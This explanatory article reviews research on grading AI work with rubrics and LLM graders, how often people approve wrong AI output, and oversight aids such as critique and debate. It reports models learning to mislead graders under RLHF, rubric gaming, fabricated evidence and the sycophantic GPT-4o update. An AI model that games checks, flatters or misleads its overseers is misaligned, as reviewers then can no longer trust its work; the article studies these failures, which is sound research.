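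A shared rubric seems to settle what graders should look for, but they can still disagree about whether the work contains it. That disagreement nearly disappears when a criterion gives a number to look up, but not when graders have to judge whether an engineer should have questioned the request.

### The same rubric in stricter hands

People increasingly use automated graders to apply rubrics, and these graders can be consistent but have very different standards from people. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models mark 56 projects by statistics students, which human teaching assistants had already marked. On the 22 criteria compared, worth 100 points in total, every model's average mark was lower than the assistants', by between 6 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 48 points (GPT-6 Sol).

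Of the seven models, Haiku had the average mark closest to the assistants' average, but its marks had the lowest correlation with theirs, 0.46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, 0.74, although it marked about 41 points lower than the assistants on average. Its average error was almost exactly the same size as its average shortfall, so it marked lower than they did nearly every time, and adding 41 points to its marks would remove much of the gap. Haiku's errors went in both directions, so adding a fixed number of points to its marks would not correct them.

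The assistants' marks aren't ground truth either. They may have made allowances for students who had never written code before the course, while the models applied the rubric literally. The models also worked from a slightly modified rubric. The experiment shows that a mark of 60 can mean different things depending on the grader, but not which grader was right.

The automated grader in the Google DeepMind study matched people much more closely, agreeing with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, probably because the criteria left little to interpret. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had passed, but passed 7.1% of those they had failed. Some of these false passes occurred because the grader gave credit for a correct value that appeared in the document even though the model's final value was different.

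### What a total score can hide

A rubric can also mislead even when its individual verdicts are sound, because a fatal mistake may lower the total score only slightly. Alexander tested this by making seven copies of a good model-written project on earthquake data, each with a different fault. The seven models then graded every copy three times against the full 26-item rubric.

| Version of the project | Average score |
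|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% |
| Data made up but described as downloaded | 14% |
| An adjustment missing from the analysis but still claimed in the paper | 90% |
| Main finding stated wrongly | 92% |
| Tests that don't test anything | 92% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% |
| Claim about causes based on an analysis that can't support one | 93% |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% |

A paper with the wrong main finding lost only three points. Some graders may have noticed the error and deducted the few points the rubric assigned to it, so the scores don't show how often graders caught it. Made-up data lowered the score much more because the rubric has a rule that gives such a project zero overall. Six of the seven models applied the rule, and Haiku gave the project 100%. The experiment used a single project, but a serious error could lose few points under any long rubric. If a clinic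 plan assigns one nurse to two rooms at once, and only one of the rubric's 20 lines concerns staffing, the plan can still score 95%.

One remedy is to make some criteria compulsory. In sudo L7, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories, which contain 374 of the benchmark's 1,287 criteria. The choice of scoring rule can greatly change the result. In the business study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when it got credit for each criterion separately, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions.

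Compulsory criteria also make the grader's mistakes more serious. Sudo L7 has about six per task. If a grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, about 26% of good attempts will fail. The automated grader in the Google DeepMind study made an error on roughly one criterion in 26, or nearly three per task for a rubric of average length. This is one reason Singh and colleagues don't report how often a model meets every criterion.

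Another option is to report the verdicts separately instead of adding them up. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, recommend this for tasks with unclear goals or criteria. They had models turn written descriptions into diagrams of who sends what to whom, and graded the diagrams on qualities such as logic and completeness. Adding worked examples to the request raised one model's logic score from about 68 to 81 but lowered its combined score. Someone who saw only the combined score would have missed that the examples improved logic and made another quality worse.

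Zhou and Shbita also advise designers to state what a benchmark leaves out and to vary the wording of its requests. They would use software to check anything with a definite answer, such as whether the diagram's code is valid, and use automated judges only for narrow questions that require judgement. For the clinic plan, software could add up the staff hours, which would give a manager more time to judge whether the plan deals with the cause of the wait.

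### Training a model on rubric scores

Rubrics matter even more when developers use them for training. In RLHF, a model learns from scores given by a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025) took these scores from rubrics instead, so that reinforcement learning could cover questions without a single checkable answer.

For each medical or scientific question in the training set, a language model wrote a list of criteria based on a reference answer. The model being trained then wrote several answers, and an automated judge scored them. In one version, the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, as in the formula above. In another, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single overall score.

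Training with rubrics improved results on HealthBench by up to about 30% compared with training on a judge's overall scores without a rubric. The version in which the judge used the criteria to give a single score generally did best. HealthBench also uses rubrics and an automated grader, so the improvement shows that the model learned to meet more criteria of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that a doctor would find the advice better.

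Training is also more likely than grading to expose a rubric's gaps. A manager who reads ten plans may never see one that meets every criterion but achieves nothing, but a model that writes thousands of plans and receives a score for each will probably learn that three changes with costs, names and a date are enough, and that finding out why patients are waiting earns no extra points.

Several findings from 2026 show that models can meet criteria without doing the task well. Zhou and Shbita tested a program that gives the same meaningless output, such as "AAA", whatever the request. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, a benchmark that mainly checks formatting instructions such as limits on length, while GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scores 19.72. The program passed some checks by accident, and the benchmark doesn't check whether an answer makes sense.

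Alexander's experiment gives a more realistic example. The seven models could see the rubric while writing their own data science projects, and they revised the projects twice after seeing a grader's scores and comments. The assignment asked for a statement about the use of AI. In 64 of the 147 final projects, this statement named the wrong developer for the model. DeepSeek's model credited Anthropic in all 21 of its projects. Someone who checked only that each project had a statement would have missed these errors.

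The revisions also raised scores, but it is hard to tell how much the work itself improved. When the six other models graded each writer's work, the average score rose from 58% for first drafts to 73% after two rounds of feedback, compared with 65% after two rounds of revision without feedback. Graders that hadn't given the feedback also preferred the revised projects, so the writers hadn't only tailored their work to one grader. But all the graders used the same rubric, so they could all have rewarded the same superficial improvements.

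These experiments show that rubrics and automated graders have gaps, but none of them trained a model on a rubric. It's reasonable to expect that a model trained this way would learn to exploit the gaps. For example, if a grader gives credit for a correct value anywhere in a document, the model could learn to list several values and let the reader choose. Zhou and Shbita cite a study that comes closer to direct evidence, in which scores on IFEval fell by up to 61.8% when researchers reordered or rephrased the instructions. Some developers train their models on requests in the same format as IFEval's, so the models may have learned the format better than the skill of following instructions, although rewording can also make a request harder.

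### Hiding, revising and supplementing the criteria

Developers can keep the criteria secret. The agents tested on sudo L7 never see the rubric, so they can't add a sentence just to satisfy a particular line. Secrecy works well for a test but less well in training, because the scores gradually reveal the criteria. If plans with three changes always score higher than plans with two, a model will learn to propose three without seeing that criterion.

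They can also revise the rubric as the model changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model and write new criteria based on the differences. This gave results up to 8% better than training on fixed rubrics alone. In the clinic example, a comparison might show that the newer plans all propose touchscreens, which could lead to a criterion about whether the changes would shorten the queue. But a flaw subtle enough to fool the person or model writing the new criteria will stay out of the rubric.

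A third safeguard is to ask for an overall judgement as well as the separate verdicts. Heiner and colleagues asked engineers which of two attempts at a task they preferred, and the two engineers chose the same one in 14 of 15 pairs. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the first engineer on 86% of the separate verdicts, about as often as the second engineer did, but on only nine of the 15 overall choices. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the first engineer on 85% of the verdicts and 14 of the choices. With only 15 pairs, the difference between the two models could be partly luck. Still, it is a reason to check overall choices as well as verdicts, since a grader can apply individual criteria about as well as a person and still prefer different work.

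An overall judgement is most useful when it conflicts with the rubric. If the chatbot's plan scores six out of six and a manager still doubts that it would work, the manager can try to say why. The reason might be that patients would still arrive all at once. Anyone can confirm that from the appointment book, and the managers can add a criterion about causes. But if the manager can say only that the nurse's plan sounds more convincing, the manager may have been swayed by good writing, which the rubric was supposed to prevent.

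## How often do people approve AI work that is wrong, and what does training on that approval do?

The false approval rate is the share of wrong work that people accept. In experiments with AI work since 2024, it has ranged from about 30% to 70%, and people were often confident when they were wrong.

The false approval rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved work that is wrong, which also depends on how much of the work was bad. Suppose a manager approves every good plan and half of the bad ones. If two of 100 plans are bad, one of the 99 approved plans will be bad. If 50 of 100 are bad, a third of the approved plans will be bad, even though the manager still rejects half of the bad ones.

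### Hidden defects in short programs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the visible checks fail, and one with a defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They moved on from a program when it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

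In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but the agent's version also merged classes when one started just as the other ended.

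The participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In the other 43, they handed over a program that was still wrong, which is a false approval rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Few of these failures happened because participants didn't check at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined something that could plausibly go wrong with that particular task, and in 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases and recognised what it meant in 30, fixing the program in 26. The other two fixes didn't come from a targeted check.

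Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect and testing the result after they had found it, so another five minutes on the other tasks would not necessarily have been enough. Participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), which may mean that they were reading or thinking.

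The share of hidden defects that people fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely delegated.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed about four in ten hidden defects both before and after seeing the agent fail, although the researchers had expected them to check more carefully afterward. How soon the defect followed the failure may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent wrote one correct program in between.

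Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It fits older research on automation, which found that people monitor a machine less closely when it has been reliable. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. If a single success makes people relax, people using an agent that rarely fails visibly will have few reminders to look for hidden mistakes.

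Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. After learning how their three first-round programs had done, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, though practice could also explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed and they were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect and they were better at recognising it. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

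The 61% figure doesn't estimate how often programmers approve wrong code in everyday work. The researchers chose defects that would pass the checks, and some were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time and the timetable defect only 8%, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. At least one participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

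These tasks had clear requirements, so applying the result to open-ended work is an inference. Managers can't prove that a clinic plan will fail with a single test, as participants could for each hidden defect, which suggests managers would approve bad plans at least as often. But a manager knows the clinic well, while the participants were judging unfamiliar code. The experiment makes high false approval rates on open-ended work plausible but doesn't measure them.

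Programmers had similar trouble in a larger experiment. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a program should behave (for example, that a list is in order after sorting). The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

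If each judgement was a yes or no, these programmers would approve 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If 20% of all assertions were wrong, about 15% of the ones they approved would still be wrong, and they would have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

### Answers from a web agent

People also miss errors in less technical work, and sometimes change their minds about what counts as an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface that lets people watch and steer an AI agent as it uses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

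In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs to do at the same time. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, the results were wrong in one of nine for ordering a pizza, five of ten for listing a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 for working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

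Participants also changed what they counted as correct as they worked. One had asked for all the tuna recipes, noticed that the agent had found five of six, and decided that five was probably enough. Others added dishes to an order after seeing the menu or asked for a different format after seeing the result. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The researchers had to adjust their own standard of correctness to follow each participant's changes.

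False approval is harder to define for open-ended work because people often learn what they want by seeing an attempt. Accepting five recipes is a mistake by the standard of the original request, but perhaps not by the standard of what the person turned out to need. People may also lower their standards because the attempt is already in front of them and fixing it would be a nuisance. A researcher could help separate these two cases by asking people beforehand what they would accept, then asking them to justify any change.

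In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries of the agent's work. They recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make an error such as misreading a price.

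The third study tested a new interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's actions. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They were right 73% of the time with the standard interface and 77% with the new one. The detailed figures imply that they approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

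People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the standard one. But people who approved a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. The interface showed a tick even when the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met. The estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people, but a display that makes people more confident without helping them catch errors is worrying.

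### When approval becomes the reward

False approval does more damage when developers train a model on people's verdicts. Suppose a model writes 100 clinic plans, 80 good and 20 bad. Managers approve 95% of the good plans and 40% of the bad ones, or 84 plans in total, of which eight are bad. Their checking is useful here because only 9.5% of the approved plans are bad, compared with 20% of all the plans.

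Suppose the developer rewards the model for plans that managers approve. Plans with flaws that managers usually catch, such as nurse hours that don't add up, are rarely rewarded, so the model learns to write fewer of them. It might write good plans instead, or it might write plans with flaws that managers usually miss, such as a wrong but convincing explanation of why patients are waiting.

If 20 plans in 100 are still bad but managers now approve 80% of the bad ones, they will approve 76 good plans and 16 bad ones. Approval rises from 84% to 92%, and the share of approved plans that are bad rises from 9.5% to 17.4%. The plans are no better than before, and managers now reject only 4 of the 20 bad ones, but the higher approval rate makes the model look better.

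In general, if a share e of the work is wrong, and graders approve a share a of correct work and a share f of wrong work, then

approval rate = (1 − e)a + ef

share of approved work that is wrong = ef / ((1 − e)a + ef).

The table uses these formulas to compare a real improvement with a shift towards errors that managers miss. Managers approve 95% of good plans throughout.

| What happens in training | Plans that are bad | Bad plans that managers approve | Approval rate | Approved plans that are bad |
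|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 40% | 84% | 9.5% |
| Half of the bad plans become good | 10% | 40% | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| The bad plans become more convincing | 20% | 80% | 92% | 17.4% |
| Both | 10% | 80% | 93.5% | 8.6% |

With these invented numbers, making the bad plans more convincing raises approval more than turning half of them into good plans. In the last row, the model writes half as many bad plans as before, but the plans that people approve are hardly any better. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell these cases apart.

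This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever managers approve, just as training on a rubric reinforces whatever the rubric rewards. Whether the model learns to write better plans or merely more convincing ones depends partly on which is easier to learn. If it can readily learn to write good plans, doing so may be the easiest way to earn approval. The risk is greater when good work is hard to produce and graders are easy to convince.

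### Early evidence and a dispute about it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF by asking people to judge whether its outputs were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew which version had produced the work, and both earned more for correct judgements.

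The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model based on Arena's public votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people mostly tested programs with a few simple inputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
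|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more likely to be correct after training, if at all. The researchers calculated the false approval rates on questions that both versions got wrong, to make the comparison fair.

The graders put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. The readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that could pass all of the three to five tests a grader wrote, and its code was harder to read.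 When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, they gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

This looks very much like the worked case, but a later review of the code found serious problems with the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reading model was usually given only a small part of each passage during training. When they checked these extracts with GPT-4o, it rated about 86% to 88% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it couldn't determine whether an answer was correct. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

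Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with a newer model and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, reversing the original result. When they used the newer model but left the passages incomplete, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found that about 30% of its problems had been cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

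The original team told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because people who judge AI work often lack information too. The critics reply that the paper never mentioned it, and that limited information would count as a major bug in a commercial system.

People in the study approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers to reading questions. Even before the disputed training, they approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs. The critics didn't repeat the human grading, and they mostly question whether ordinary RLHF would produce such misleading models, not how people graded the outputs. In the one setting they reran, they used a model that could learn to answer correctly and a reward that could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and the model mostly learned to answer correctly.

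That is somewhat reassuring for tasks where graders can see what matters, but less so for a clinic plan, because the manager may not know why patients are waiting and the model may not have that information either. Such tasks may be closer to the flawed experiment than to the corrected one, though nobody has shown this directly. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

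### A flattering update to ChatGPT

A related problem appeared on a much larger scale in ChatGPT when OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

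The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

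Some testers had noticed before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI still decided to launch it because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style, and hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

The episode doesn't provide a false approval rate, because a thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean that the user judged the answer correct, and some people may want encouragement. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once. But the episode is clear evidence that people's approval of single answers can be a poor guide to whether a model is good for them. For example, a user may enjoy hearing that a risky plan is brilliant, act on it, and regret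 it a month later.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants. Changes to training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study didn't test training on graders' approval, however. Neither did the 2026 experiments with programmers and web agents, because they didn't compare the same model before and after such training. The evidence that graders often approve wrong work is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on their approval makes the problem worse.

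### Is human review incoherent?

Many organisations respond to unreliable AI by requiring a person to approve its output. In a July 2026 preprint about policing, Relins and Birks argue that this safeguard is incoherent for many of the tasks people now give to general-purpose AI.

They accept that human oversight can work for a narrow tool. Software that estimates someone's risk of reoffending has a known error rate, and an officer can weigh its score against facts the software didn't have, without repeating the calculation. A general-purpose model that summarises a case file is doing the officer's own analytical work. The officer has to know what is in the file to notice that the summary leaves out something important, but an officer who has read the whole file hardly needs the summary. An organisation therefore can't fully have both the time saving and a meaningful check.

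The argument is strongest for omissions, because a summary can read well without showing what it left out. It is weaker when a reviewer can test a result without redoing the work, as with the charge and the equal refund. Many tasks fall between these cases. In GDPval, experts reviewed a document in about a quarter of the time a professional would need to produce it, but the review time doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

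The alternative is to review less of the work, but more thoroughly. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegation, and that people mainly need help to recognise when their evidence is too weak to support approval. An organisation could, for example, audit 200 randomly chosen approved outputs by having skilled people work out the right answer to each from scratch. What they learn would apply to thousands of outputs that nobody redoes. In the worked case, such an audit would find about 19 bad plans before training and about 35 afterwards. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large, so the audit would reveal that more of the approved plans were bad even as the approval rate rose.

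However, an audit does little for a victim whose case summary is wrong and isn't in the sample. Relins and Birks argue that the stakes are hard to know in advance, which makes it difficult to review every high-stakes output instead. A supervisor may later rely on a routine summary when deciding whether somebody is at risk. Many minor uses can also add up to a large influence on what a police force knows. Random audits partly address this problem, since they include work that nobody thought was important.

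More expertise and feedback would also help, but only up to a point. Participants did better after seeing their earlier results. Advanced programmers fixed far more hidden defects than beginners did, but still left 43% of them in place. Planted errors, like the exam boards' hidden answers, might also keep reviewers alert if organisations promptly told them which ones they had missed. However, the evidence that alertness fades after one success comes from only six people.

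"Incoherent" fairly describes asking a busy officer to approve every summary, catch its omissions and still save most of the time, but it doesn't describe a system that spends some of the saved time on careful audits. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause their operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have better methods and evidence about specific police tasks. Audits of past cases could supply some of that evidence during a pause, as long as the auditors can agree on what a correct summary should have included.

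## Can AI assistance help people judge what they could not judge alone?

A thorough review can take as long as doing the work again, so AI researchers have looked for ways for AI to help people check AI work. Methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they couldn't judge well alone are called scalable oversight. Some of these methods have made people's verdicts more accurate in experiments, usually by a modest amount. But nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about whether the methods help people judge open-ended work like business plans or short stories.

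### Critique, decomposition and debate

Suppose the clinic's manager is considering the chatbot's plan for a second receptionist, a check-in touchscreen and clearer signs, and hasn't noticed that the real problem is the nine o'clock queue.

A second AI system can help by critiquing the plan. The manager asks it for the plan's most serious problem and a way to confirm it. It replies that patients would still arrive together and queue for the same doctors, and points to the appointment book. The manager checks the book and sees that the critic is right. Finding the flaw might have taken the manager days, but confirming it takes a minute. The manager does have to confirm it, because critics also make problems up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and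 code, even though some of the flaws the critiques described were imaginary.

Another is decomposition, which splits one hard judgement into several easier ones. An AI system might suggest asking how many patients arrive at nine, how long check-in takes, and how long patients wait afterwards. The manager can answer all of these by watching the waiting room for a morning. If check-in takes three of the forty minutes, speeding it up can save at most three minutes. However, somebody has to choose the right questions and put the answers together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions may still require judgements on which experts disagree. Decomposition helps only if the smaller questions are easier than the original one. Errors in the answers can also be correlated, which matters a lot in safety assessments of AI.

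In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. One system argues that the plan would shorten the wait and the other that it wouldn't. Ideally, each exchange narrows the dispute. If the first system says slow check-in causes the wait and the second replies that the queue forms outside the doctors' rooms, the manager only has to find out where people are waiting. Debate rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

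None of these methods can produce a verdict on the plan until someone decides which wait to shorten. A critic can object that the plan ignores the three-week wait for an appointment, but that is a flaw only if the manager wanted to shorten that wait. Decomposition eventually reaches a question that can't be answered from records, such as how many extra days' delay would be worth half an hour less in the waiting room. Two debaters could both tell the truth, one about the average patient and the other about those who wait longest. By picking a winner, the manager would be choosing a goal while seeming to judge a plan. The assistance can still show the manager that there is a choice to make.

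### Putting the helper between two groups of people

To test whether such help works, researchers need a helper that knows more than the people it helps, and a way to tell when it has misled them. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021, in which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and that of specialists. The non-experts use the model to do a task as well as they can, without help from the specialists. The specialists then judge the results. The non-experts are in the same position as people supervising a system that knows more than anyone, except that the specialists can catch their mistakes.

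Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of specialists. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes.

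| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. This was partly because they tested its answers. They asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

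The experiment was small, with five participants for each set of questions. The researchers excluded the best participant from each set because that person did better alone than the model did. This suits the design, which requires non-experts, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. The model's help made people more confident than they should have been. On the exam questions where the group's combined answer had the highest confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

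The model is now far out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current assistant would help. But it is still relevant to open-ended work that participants found the model less useful for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, because it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence.

Early debate experiments also used these stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so their quotations gave the judge evidence the judge otherwise lacked. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this setting. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, and found weak effects or none when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence, not from better checking.

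These experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Judges did worse with an adviser than with a debate, but the researchers had told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in an early experiment with human judges to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

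### Can debate correct a false belief?

The most detailed recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 507 judgements across five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each topic had a true general belief and a false one, for example that supersonic aircraft exist and that nobody has managed to build them. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with the false belief.

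Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, the judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judge then chose again. In a separate experiment, the judge instead questioned a single adviser assigned either the true or the false statement.

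| What judges received | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| A debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| A debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
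| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and researchers usually look for a value below .05. Carro and colleagues adjusted their p-values upwards because they ran several tests. For the related-subject question, the p-value comes from comparing final accuracy with guessing.

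The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates how much debate helped. These percentages fit a group of about 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. People who are guessing should get half right on average, so a group that starts with unlucky guesses will tend to improve if some of its members guess again. The judges in the other four experiments started at between 50% and 52%, which suggests that this group was unlucky. Its final score could also be due to chance, since 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time.

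However, accuracy also rose in the two experiments where judges read a debate before a discussion. If we combine these with the first group, using the group sizes that the percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than 16, and judges still got about four in ten judgements wrong.

The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. The experiment tested whether people could tell when an adviser was arguing for a false statement, and they couldn't. Because the adviser defended the false statement half the time, someone who always believed it would have been right only half the time. Advice from an honest chatbot could still help, since someone who always believes it will be right as often as the chatbot is. The experiment also gives only weak evidence that debate works better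 than a single adviser, because a final gap of nine points between groups of this size could easily be chance.

Voting improved accuracy more than discussion among people after the debate, which left it almost unchanged at 62.2%. The researchers calculated the votes from answers that people had already given. The simple majority was about as accurate as one would expect, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time have a correct majority about 63% of the time. In the vote weighted by confidence, one person with a confidence of 90 outweighs two people with a confidence of 40 each.

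Judges' confidence after a debate was also somewhat informative. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. An organisation could act only on these high-confidence verdicts, but it would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence doesn't establish this. For example, someone who learns from a debate that the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights might conclude that such aircraft existed and answer a question about a later crash correctly. Accuracy on related questions was 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0), and the data are consistent with a true figure anywhere from 49% to 67%. Accuracy was about the same on the original questions, but the comparison is too imprecise to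 show that the benefit was equal.

The answer key also has weaknesses, since the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialists checked them. One statement marked false is that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then abandoned it as unviable. Much of that is true, because the government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this history might have scored lower because of it.

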